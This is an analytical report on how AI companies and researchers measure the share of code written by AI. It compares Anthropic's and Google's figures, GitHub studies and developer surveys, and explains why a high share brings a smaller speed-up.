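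Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that better models alone won't change this. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, and think AI shortens only the execution. Anthropic is less sure that the limit is permanent, and suggests that models might acquire judgement as they have other skills they once lacked. The progress on open-ended tasks gives this view some support, since choosing a method also takes judgement and Claude had been poor at such tasks six months earlier. But finding a faulty setting is quite different from deciding what customers need or taking responsibility for the result.

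The January forecast has about a month left. "Most" may already be true at Anthropic if we count only the technical tasks, but "all" looks very unlikely.

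## How the AI companies count their AI-written code

Anthropic described its AI-written code only in ranges and estimates until June 2026, when it reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Google has published percentages for longer, and its latest is 75 percent. The two companies may not be counting the same thing, and Google has changed its own formula at least once. For March 2025, one Google formula gave 29 percent and another gave 71 percent.

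### Anthropic's 80 percent

Anthropic's 80 percent is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. This measure leaves out one-off code. It is close to the rule that Greenblatt had proposed the previous October, when he put the share at about 50 percent.

Anthropic's leaders had been giving a higher number, "90% or more". In a footnote, Anthropic explains that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

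Both figures could easily be right. If Claude writes 81 percent of the merged lines and 95 percent of the one-off code, its share of all the code reaches 90 percent once the company produces 1.8 lines of one-off code for every merged line. That ratio seems quite possible at a company that constantly runs experiments. But the leaders' figure is an estimate, and Anthropic gives no count of one-off code to support it.

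Anthropic calls the 80 percent figure conservative even as a measure of merged code, partly because its system for attributing lines has gaps. A coding agent can label its commits or log what it wrote, but an engineer who copies a function from a chat window may leave no record of its source. Any line written by Claude that the system misses falls into the other 20 percent.

That 20 percent also includes code that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Programmers have long used tools that produce code by fixed rules, such as a program that reads the description of a database and generates the files for accessing it. These files can be very long, and they count towards Anthropic's total, so they lower Claude's share.

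As an invented example, suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines and attributes 810 of them to Claude. Of the other 190, Claude wrote 40 that the system missed, an ordinary tool generated 100, and people typed 50. The published share would be 81 percent, but Claude would have written 94 percent of the lines that came from either Claude or a person (850 of 900). Anthropic hasn't published the real breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether the true correction is this large or only a point or two.

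Some errors could also push the figure up. If Claude moves a human-written function to a new file, a simple line count might credit Claude with the whole function. If an engineer rewrites half of Claude's draft before merging it, the count might still credit Claude with the rewritten lines. Anthropic doesn't say how it handles either case, so its word "conservative" applies only to the errors it lists.

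Attribution may have affected the starting figure more. Anthropic puts Claude's share in the low single digits before February 2025, but engineers then were mostly pasting in code from a chatbot, which is the hardest kind to trace, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. Some of the later rise may therefore have come from engineers switching to a tool that leaves better records, though this can explain only a small part of a rise to 80 percent.

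The footnote makes clear which code Anthropic counts. But it doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the count, so it falls short of the explanation of the method that Greenblatt had asked for.

### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic isn't quite consistent about the baseline for this figure. Its introduction says that engineers "on average" ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Output had already begun to climb in 2025, so that baseline is higher than the 2024 one. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The comparison with 2024 is probably the one to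 use, because Anthropic states it more exactly and plots it quarter by quarter.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it surveyed its research staff in March 2026, they estimated their own gain at about fourfold.

There are good reasons to accept the warning. Claude can write long code as easily as short code, while a person who has to type every line has more reason to be brief. The quality of the lines has also varied. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the following spring, though some disagreed.

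Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic had managed without them, so it would be odd to value them at four years of an engineer's salary.

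Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious reason to pad the count. That makes the eightfold rise better evidence that engineers changed how they work, regardless of how useful the extra code was.

### Do the two figures fit together?

The two figures also allow an estimate of how much code people at Anthropic still write by hand. The estimate uses the amount of code a typical engineer merged per day in 2024 as its unit, and assumes that "low single digits" means 3 percent.

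| Lines merged per engineer per day | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Claude | about 0.03 | at least 6.4 |
| Not attributed to Claude | about 0.97 | at most 1.6 |
| Total | 1 | 8 |

In the second row, unattributed code per engineer could be as much as 65 percent higher than in 2024, even though many engineers at the company say they have stopped writing code. If people had typed all of it, they would be typing far more than they did before they had Claude, while also directing and reviewing four times as much code from Claude, which is very hard to believe. A good part of the unattributed code must be generated files and lines by Claude that the system missed.

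Generated files could account for the whole remainder. If ordinary tools produced 20 percent of the merged lines in 2024, and generated files then grew at the same rate as everything else, they would come to 1.6 in 2026, and people would have typed none of the remainder. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the real proportion was close to 20 percent.

The calculation assumes that the two figures cover the same codebase and the same people, that May was representative of the whole quarter, and that "more than 80 percent" means only slightly more. If the share were 87.5 percent, the remainder would be exactly 1, about what it was in 2024, and there would be much less to explain. But a company with a share of 87 percent would probably have said "more than 85".

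The weakest assumption is that the typical engineer is close to the average. If "typical" means the median, a few engineers who each run many agents could push the average increase well above eightfold, which would make the unattributed remainder even larger.

The same numbers give a rough minimum for Claude's share, excluding generated files. Engineers are unlikely to type more now than they did in 2024, so if their 2024 output counts as 1, their part is now at most 1 and Claude's is at least 6.4. Claude would then have written at least 86 percent of their combined lines. Its share passes 90 percent if engineers type less than about 70 percent of what they did in 2024.

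Anthropic had probably reached 90 percent on this measure by May 2026, since many of its programmers have nearly stopped typing code. That would be within the period Greenblatt predicted, December 2025 to June 2026, and at most eight months after the last date in Amodei's forecast. The estimate rests on two rounded figures from the company, so it could be off by several points. It also depends on leaving out generated files, which is reasonable when comparing people with AI, but Anthropic included those files in its headline figure.

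### Google's two formulas

Since 2022, Google has published figures on how much of its code AI writes. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* described an early autocomplete tool that more than 10,000 of its programmers were using, and put AI's share of the code they added at 2.6 percent.

By June 2024, Google's figure was 50 percent. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, calculated it by dividing the number of characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed. They left out anything that engineers copied and pasted.

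Less than five months later, on an earnings call that Futurism quotes, Pichai gave investors his figure of more than a quarter, about half the earlier one, and said that engineers reviewed and accepted the code. Fortune (2024) presented Pichai's figure as a sign that the company's AI efforts were producing results. The two figures must have measured different things, since AI had not become worse at writing Google's code.

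The likely explanation appeared in January 2026. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give a newer formula that adds pasted text to the total. With a for accepted AI characters, t for typed characters and c for copied and pasted ones, the two versions are:

2024 formula: share = a / (a + t)

Newer formula: share = a / (a + t + c)

The newer formula ignores pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files, presumably so that someone duplicating a large file doesn't skew the count. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that over four weeks in March 2025, AI's share was 28.7 percent with pasted text in the total and 70.6 percent without it.

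The gap comes from pasted text, which only the lower figure counts. Of every 100 characters that went into Google's code editor, about 29 were accepted AI suggestions. Since those 29 made up 70.6 percent of the accepted and typed characters combined, engineers must have typed only about 12, and the other 59 or so were pasted. So in the month Amodei made his forecast, Google's engineers were already accepting more than twice as many characters from AI as they typed.

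Pichai's public figures match the newer formula much better than the old one. He said more than 25 percent in October 2024 and around 30 percent in April 2025, and the 28.7 percent from March falls between them. Under the old formula, he could have claimed more than half both times. Google had probably started counting pasted text by October 2024, though Pichai may have been using a third measure that happened to give similar results.

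Neither formula is clearly right. Copying existing code isn't the same as writing it, which is a reason to leave pasted text out. But some of the pasted text may have come from a chatbot. The old formula ignores that text, and the newer one counts it as not written by AI.

Both formulas also measure what happens in the editor rather than what reaches the shared codebase, so a suggestion still counts if an engineer accepts it and deletes it a minute later. Accepted suggestions averaged 62 characters, roughly a line of code. Engineers were deciding what to write, line by line, while AI finished many of the lines, so the 70.6 percent doesn't mean that AI was producing 70 percent of Google's software by itself.

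Even the speed of the tool affected the share. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe a change that stored and reused recent suggestions so that the tool kept up better with people's typing. Engineers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, and AI's share rose by 41 percent, which would turn a share of 20 percent into about 28. The change made the tool more useful but did not make the AI better at programming.

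### From 50 to 75 percent

Google's figure for AI-written new code rose from 50 percent in autumn 2025 to 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. The increase looks very sudden. The company's chief financial officer was still putting the figure at about 50 percent on 4 February 2026, according to Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New* (2026), and Pichai announced 75 percent eleven weeks later.

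If people at Google kept writing the same amount of code by hand, AI's output would have to triple for its share to rise from 50 to 75 percent. That could happen in eleven weeks if a large company gave coding agents to most of its engineers at once, but it is more plausible if the finance chief was repeating the autumn figure, because AI's output would then have had about half a year to triple.

Google may also have changed what it was counting. An agent that edits files directly doesn't offer suggestions for an engineer to accept or type at the keyboard, so the published formulas don't cover its work. Google must have extended or replaced its measure as its engineers moved to agents. Particle News noted in April that the company hadn't said whether its 75 percent referred to lines, accepted suggestions, commits, pull requests or merged changes.

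Pichai's wording does not reliably show what Google's figure counts. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he described the code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. This sounds like code that has passed review, which would make the figure similar to Anthropic's. But he had used nearly the same words in October 2024, when his figure was consistent with a count of characters in the editor.

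In February 2026, Android Authority compared "about half" at Google with "nearly all" at Anthropic. Anthropic probably was ahead, since its staff had adopted agents early and were working on much newer code. But Google's two formulas gave figures 42 percentage points apart for March 2025, so a gap of 40 or 50 points between companies that count differently isn't strong evidence of how far ahead Anthropic was.

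Google's percentages also cover only new code. Most of the software it runs presumably predates these tools, so 75 percent of new code could still be a small part of its codebase.

Google has since played down the number. In his July remarks to investors, Pichai gave no share of AI-written code, but said that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year job in three months (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In October he said that the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026). The day before that report, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still quoted the April figure.

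Pichai has a point, because a share of 75 percent can rise by only a third before it reaches 100, however much more code the AI produces. But one team's delivery date is even harder for outsiders to interpret, because nobody can check how long the job would have taken without AI, and a company naturally picks its best example.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

The other large companies have disclosed even less about how they count. Nadella didn't say how Microsoft calculated its figure of 20 to 30 percent. He described it as a share of the code in the company's repositories, which would literally include decades of work from before modern AI, but he probably meant new code. He also attributed the code to "software", which could include the ordinary code generators whose output Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude.

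Meta's figure is a target, so it doesn't show how much its engineers actually used AI. In 2026 the company reportedly wanted 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. This is a much weaker standard than Google's 75 percent. If every engineer commits the same amount, Meta could hit the target with AI involved in only about 49 percent of its code. Using AI "for" a piece of code might also mean only asking it for help.

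OpenAI has reported the amount of code rather than who wrote it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures. A November follow-up with the same main title includes lines of code changed among its measures of output.

Counting changed lines avoids having to decide whether a person or an AI wrote each one. But the count usually includes deleted lines as well as new ones. By that method, the thirty days of work that Cherny reported would count as 78,000 changed lines, though the code grew by about 2,000. OpenAI's measure therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 80 percent or Google's 75 percent.

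### Who has checked the figures

No outsider is known to have repeated the count at any of these companies. A research workshop accepted a paper containing Google's figures for March 2025, but reviewers don't normally see a company's logs, so they can judge whether a formula makes sense but can't check whether the company applied it correctly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The outside researchers had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Readers can't use the assessment to verify the 80 percent, though it is valuable on its own subject.

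All the percentages below come from companies that sell AI coding tools and benefit from high numbers. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is the most trustworthy of the recent ones, because the company said which lines it counted and published a lower number than the one its leaders had been using.

| Company | Date | Figure | What is counted | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2022 | 2.6% | Code that programmers using an autocomplete tool added | Google only |
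| Google | June 2024 | 50% | Accepted AI characters, out of accepted and typed characters | Google only |
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25% | "New code", with no formula given | Google only |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic only |
| Google | March 2025 | 70.6% | Accepted AI characters, out of accepted and typed characters | Google; a workshop accepted the paper |
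| Google | March 2025 | 28.7% | The same, with most pasted text added to the total | Google; a workshop accepted the paper |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | "New code", with no formula given | Google only |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | "New code" that engineers approved, with no formula given | Google only |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | Anthropic only |
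| Anthropic | By June 2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments (leaders' estimate) | Anthropic only |

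## How much code AI writes outside the AI companies

The broadest reading of Amodei's forecast covers all the code that programmers write, at banks and game studios as well as at Anthropic. No one keeps a worldwide record of which code AI wrote, so researchers have to estimate its share by looking for its style in finished code, searching for marks that AI tools leave behind, or asking programmers.

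Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. Many of its projects are open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code. Most companies keep their code private, so outsiders can usually learn about it only from surveys.

### Recognising AI's style

The most careful estimate covers the end of 2024, just before Amodei spoke. In a study published in Science in January 2026, Daniotti et al. trained a classifier to tell whether a person or an AI had written a Python function. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

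A classifier learns from examples whose answers are already known. For examples of human code, the team used functions from 2018, before AI tools could write anything useful. Programming styles change, so they added human solutions to sets of test problems from 2022 and 2024.

They then made an AI counterpart for each human function. One language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from the description alone. Both functions in a pair did much the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. If one model had done both steps, its version might have stayed too close to the original. An earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), reports using 4,000 human examples and the models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

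Given one human-written and one AI-written function it had not seen before, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time. The team ran it on 5 million functions that 160,097 developers in six countries contributed to GitHub between 2019 and 2024. According to the earlier version of the paper, they kept a function only if a commit had changed more than 80 percent of its lines, which excluded small fixes to old code.

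Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and the team corrected for them with a formula:

share = (d − f) / (t − f)

Here d is the fraction of all functions that the classifier flags as AI-written, t is the fraction of AI-written functions that it flags, and f is the fraction of human-written functions that it flags. Suppose it flags 90 percent of AI-written functions, 10 percent of human-written ones, and 33 percent of all functions on GitHub. The estimated share of functions written by AI is then (0.33 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 29 percent.

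The actual result for the United States at the end of 2024 was 29 percent, though the error rates in the example are invented. Germany and France were at 23 to 24 percent and India at 20. An earlier version of the paper, which put the United States at 30 percent, had Russia at about 15 and China at about 12. American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. Across all the American developers, going from no AI to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits, but only experienced developers seemed to get more done. Those early in their careers showed no significant gain.

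The estimate could be too low or too high. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI. If it caught only 80 percent of AI functions in the example above, the true share would be 33 percent. But programmers who read a lot of AI code may start to write like it, and the classifier would then flag too many functions. Many real functions also mix human and AI code, while each training example came from either a person or a model.

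Daniotti et al. see some support for their estimate in the similar percentages that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed, but this support is weak because companies count their AI-written code so differently.

The study's data end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so they cover autocomplete and chatbots, not agents. They are most useful as a baseline for judging the forecast. AI's share in the United States had risen from roughly zero to 29 percent in about four years. For Amodei to be right about all code, that share had to triple in the six months after he spoke, and the lower shares in the other five countries had to grow even more.

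### Searching for the marks of agents

Autocomplete leaves no record in the finished code, but coding agents often leave traces. An agent may list itself as a commit's co-author or open a pull request from a branch (a working copy of the code) labeled with its name. Many projects also contain a file of standing instructions for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues compiled a long list of these marks in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted agents to some extent by October 2025. They repeated the search on 21 February 2026 and, in *Agentic Much?* (2026), put the share at 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 projects. To exclude tiny and abandoned projects, they required at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits, ten stars from other users and some recent activity.

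The lower figure counts only projects with visible signs of agent use. About 12 percent had agent files or mentioned them in their settings, and another 10 percent had no such files but had commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. The higher figure, 29 percent, adds a guess about hidden use. It assumes that commits reveal 61 percent of the agent users among projects without files, the same proportion as among projects with them.

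A project counts as an adopter if it used an agent even once, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much code the agents wrote. Among projects with visible agent commits, the median share of commits made with an agent's help was 6.7 percent. The median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a commit by a person alone. If every commit were the median size for its type, a project with 6.7 percent agent-assisted commits would get about 17 percent of its new lines from them.

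Use also varied between projects. Agent files appeared in 26 percent of the youngest projects but only 8 percent of those more than about a decade old. This fits the pattern at the AI companies, where the highest figures came from people working on new codebases. Among large organisations, the figure was 26 percent for Microsoft's public projects, 10 percent for Google's and 2 percent for those of HashiCorp, which makes software for running data centres.

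### Why the counts are too low

In a much larger census, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories (stored codebases with their histories). Their work shows that a search for only one kind of mark can miss many of the agents' commits, because agents leave different marks. Some commit from their own accounts, which researchers can look up. Others sign the message describing the commit, or add their name to the programmer's. Some work entirely under the programmer's identity and leave at most a settings file.

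Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits in the archive's October 2025 snapshot by looking up the bot account. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the account lookup had caught just 3.3 percent of the commits they could find. Nearly all the rest listed someone else as the author and mentioned Claude only in the message.

The thirtyfold gap applies to one agent and one way of searching, so it doesn't justify multiplying other estimates of AI use by thirty. Robbes and colleagues had already searched files, commit messages and pull requests. But the gap makes any count that relies on a single mark hard to trust. A census of pull requests alone would have missed 79 percent of the projects where the commit search found Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex had the opposite pattern, with more pull requests than any other agent and almost no commits in its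 own name.

Even the combined count is a lower bound. Users can switch the signatures off, and some commit an agent's work by hand. Merging a pull request as one combined commit can also remove the agent's signature. The archive is incomplete too. A GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues on 20 October 2025 found about 2.7 million commits with Claude's address, three times the census total, though part of the difference may come from duplicate projects that the census removed. Few commits seem to be wrongly flagged. When the team checked about 400 flagged commits by hand for the February study, only 2 percent were clearly wrong.

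### The newest counts

The most recent dated figure for agents' share of public commits comes from the blog post *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 repositories that other software depends on heavily. It found that 5.3 percent of their commits in July 2026 declared some use of AI, up from 0.5 percent in August 2025. For the first half of 2026, the blog post found 4.1 percent, while the analyst firm RedMonk found less than 1 percent, but RedMonk looked at only fifteen large projects and two kinds of declaration. The declared share is therefore rising fast from a very low level, at least in these repositories, where a careless change can break thousands of other programs.

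GitHub reports a much higher share for pull requests across its whole site. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record activity on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of over 40 percent of September's pull requests, up from 17 percent in March. This is probably the best evidence of how common agents have become, but a programmer may rewrite or reject a first draft, and GitHub sells its own coding agent.

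Judging by the same figures, a good deal of AI work seems to carry no label. GitHub counted 110 million agent-drafted requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Together with the two percentages, these counts imply that the remaining requests grew from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People are unlikely to have raised their output that much in six months. Some of the increase probably came from unmarked agents, and some from simpler bots that do jobs such as updating old components.

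Outsiders who sample public pull requests find fewer signs of agents. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, looked at the 1,990 most recent requests in data up to 1 December and found an agent's mark on 17.8 percent. Its *Agent Trends* page had shown 32.5 percent in late September and 21 percent at the end of October. At GitHub's current volume, 1,990 requests is at most a few minutes of traffic, so the result may depend heavily on the time of day and on which country's programmers are awake. The drop therefore doesn't mean that programmers are using agents less.

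The share also varies by programming language. In July, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* found marks of coding agents on 38 percent of public pull requests in Swift, a language for iPhone apps, but on 12 percent in C++, which programmers often use where speed matters.

The total amount of code is also growing so quickly that any estimate of AI's share is hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion. If people had kept committing at the old rate, their usual work would account for only one-sixth of the new total. But commits are a poor measure of how much code is written. Replit's popular agent, for example, records a commit each time its user types a request, however little it changes. Many of the new commits may also come from people who could not program before, whose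 projects add to AI's share without replacing code that professionals used to write.

### Asking programmers

Surveys can cover the private code that these searches miss. In surveys from 2026, Sonar, which sells software for checking code, reported that AI accounted for 42 percent of developers' code, and JetBrains, which makes widely used code editors, reported 47 percent. Both figures are based on programmers' own estimates, and few people keep track of who wrote each line.

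Sonar's figure covers a broad category, code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". A programmer who asks a chatbot how to fix a bug and then types the fix herself could reasonably count that code. If AI assisted with but did not write a third of the code in Sonar's figure, it wrote only 28 percent of the respondents' code.

Averaging people's answers can also give a very different result from adding up their code. Suppose one programmer writes 1,000 lines a month, 20 percent of them with AI, and another writes 9,000 lines, 90 percent with AI. The average of their answers is 55 percent, but AI wrote 83 percent of their combined code. Heavy users of agents tend to produce far more lines, as Anthropic's engineers have shown, so such an average may understate AI's share of the total.

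The figure could also be too low or too high because of who responds and what they admit. Daniotti et al. cite research suggesting that people under-report their use of AI at work because they fear being judged. But AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Sonar and JetBrains could also benefit from high numbers, since Sonar sells a way to check AI's code and JetBrains sells AI tools.

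The five-point difference between the surveys is too small to show that AI's share was growing, because the two companies questioned different people. Surveys of how many programmers use AI don't measure how much code it writes. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92 percent of developers said they used AI coding tools. Usage could be that high when AI wrote a small fraction of the code, because someone who accepts one suggestion a day counts as a user.

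### What the evidence implies for the forecast

| Source | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | End of 2024 | 29% in the US | Python functions in public projects that AI wrote |
| Robbes and colleagues | October 2025 | 15–20% | GitHub projects with any trace of an agent |
| Robbes and colleagues | February 2026 | 22–29% | The same, with an allowance for hidden use in the higher figure |
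| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | July 2026 | 5.3% | Commits to heavily used projects that declare AI |
| GitHub, in EconoTimes | September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests that an agent drafted |
| Amplifying | 1 December 2026 | 17.8% | Recent public pull requests with an agent's mark |
| Sonar | 2026 | 42% | Code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", by developers' estimates |
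| JetBrains | 2026 | 47% | AI's share of code, by developers' estimates |

These percentages are shares of different things, so averaging them would make no sense. A project can count toward the 22 to 29 percent with only one AI commit in a thousand. The figures can still set rough limits on the share of code that AI wrote.

Even under very generous assumptions, AI's share of new code in September 2025 falls far short of Amodei's forecast. Suppose that 20 percent of projects used agents and that AI wrote all the new code in them. Elsewhere, suppose it wrote 29 percent, which was the American share at the end of 2024. If all projects produced equal amounts of code, AI would have written about 43 percent of the total. Doubling the number of projects with agents, to allow for hidden use, raises this only to 57 percent.

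For AI to have written close to 90 percent of the world's code, its share of private code would have had to be far higher than its share of public code. There is little reason to think it was, since Google's figure that autumn was 50 percent. If the six-month forecast is read as covering all the world's code, it was wrong by a large margin. AI was not close to writing "essentially all" code in March 2026 either, when agents drafted 17 percent of GitHub's pull requests.

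Late 2026 is harder to judge. If agents wrote all the code in 40 percent of pull requests, and those requests were the same average length as the others, AI would have to write five-sixths of the remaining code to reach 90 percent of the total. But agents' contributions are probably longer. If they are longer than the others by the same ratio as the commits in the February study, they contain about 65 percent of the new lines, and AI would need to write about 70 percent of the rest.

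That is possible, because much AI-written code seems to go unmarked, but the surveys suggest that AI writes a much smaller share of a typical programmer's code. AI probably wrote more than half of the new lines on GitHub by the autumn of 2026. There is no good evidence that it wrote 90 percent, and it may have written far less of the long-established software that other programs depend on.

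## Why a high share of AI-written code can bring a much smaller speed-up

When AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, the speed-up can be much less than tenfold, even though people write only a tenth of it. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that the gain would be less than twofold. Anthropic's own staff gave much higher estimates a few months later, but those were still far below ten.

### The rest of the job

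Engineers also spend time working out what a program should do, reading old code, checking colleagues' changes and sitting in meetings. An AI that only writes code doesn't shorten any of this. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. His argument is now known as Amdahl's law:

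S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the total time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 30 percent of them, or 12 hours, writing code. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, it takes 1.2 hours. The other 28 hours stay the same, so she finishes in 29.2 hours what used to take 40. The whole job has become about 1.37 times faster:

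S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.37

Even if the code appeared instantly, she would still need the 28 hours, and the job would be only 1.43 times faster. The gain is much larger for someone who spends most of the week writing code.

| Time spent writing code | Writing is twice as fast | Writing is ten times as fast | Writing is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
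| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.67 times | 3.57 times | 5 times |

The formula doesn't include the share of code written by AI, and a share of 90 percent doesn't imply that writing is ten times as fast. The engineer may still type the hardest tenth of the lines, which took half of her writing time before AI. In that case AI saves her at most six hours, and the job is at most 1.18 times as fast. If she also spends four hours a week telling the agent what she wants and reading what it produces, the gain shrinks to about 5 percent.

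Amdahl's law can also make AI look less useful than it is. The calculation above assumes that AI does nothing for the other 28 hours, but coding agents now help people read old code, find faults and review changes. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei used the law to explain why the speed-up would keep growing. He said Anthropic still had to remove the obstacles to AI doing the whole cycle of work, and that this was among its biggest priorities.

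### Code that used to cost too much

The formula also assumes that the engineer does the same work as before, only sooner. In practice, when code becomes easier to produce, people ask for more of it, including code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before.

Suppose an engineer used to make ten changes a week, each taking four hours. With AI, each takes half an hour, so she makes 80 and produces eight times as much code. She was presumably already choosing the ten most useful changes. If those are worth 10 points each and the 70 new ones average 1 point each, the value of her week's work rises from 100 points to 170, or 1.7 times as much.

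Measuring time saved would also miss this difference, because she would never have made most of the 80 changes without AI. Making them all by hand would take 320 hours, so by that measure AI would seem to have made her eight times as fast.

The points are invented, and in a real company the extra changes could be worth much more or much less. But new work of this kind is common at Anthropic, where staff estimated in 2025 that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This is one reason to doubt that the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer came with a similar rise in useful work.

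More people are writing code, too. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said on a podcast that its designers and product managers now contribute code (reported in Richmond 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). A designer who can fix a button without waiting for an engineer saves them both some trouble. Her code adds to the company's total, but it isn't evidence that the engineers have become faster.

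### Review and testing

Someone has to check all this code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that their developers were stretched thin and often skimmed pull requests.

Anthropic was launching a product that reviews code, so it had a commercial reason to stress the problem. But engineers elsewhere describe it too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, relays accounts of developers who now approve any change to which an AI reviewer has no real objection. It also describes those who still read carefully as feeling overloaded. These are anecdotes, and nobody has shown how common it is to rely on the AI reviewer in this way.

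Anthropic responded by having Claude do more of the reviewing, and a team of agents now examines nearly every pull request at the company. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on old changes and found that using it on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so this is a substantial help, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

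Automated review can also become a large job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental picture of how it works.

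The amount of code to check has grown a lot since the spring. In a post about its source control, the system that stores a company's code and its history, Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is an average and the second seems to be a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the ninth. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

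Reading 30,000 changes at just ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 600 people. People at Anthropic very probably don't read most of this code with any care. Fung made a similar point in June when she said that coding was no longer the bottleneck and asked, "how do we think about verification?"

The company's test system also came under strain. Before a change is merged, servers automatically build and test the software, a process called continuous integration (CI). Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. Running every test on every change would take far too long, so the company relies on a service that selects the tests a change might affect. Engineers patched this service three times before they found a lasting solution.

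Source control was another bottleneck. The CI system fetches a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, according to a passage Willison quotes. The company decided its existing tools couldn't keep up. Seven people built a replacement, and the migration took five months.

These delays didn't stop the growth for long, however. Anthropic was merging many times more changes in September than in March, when it called review a bottleneck. Agents may split work into smaller changes, so the amount of code probably grew less than the number of merges. The slow part of the job in Amdahl's formula can get faster, because a company can rebuild its test system or hand some of its reviewing to AI.

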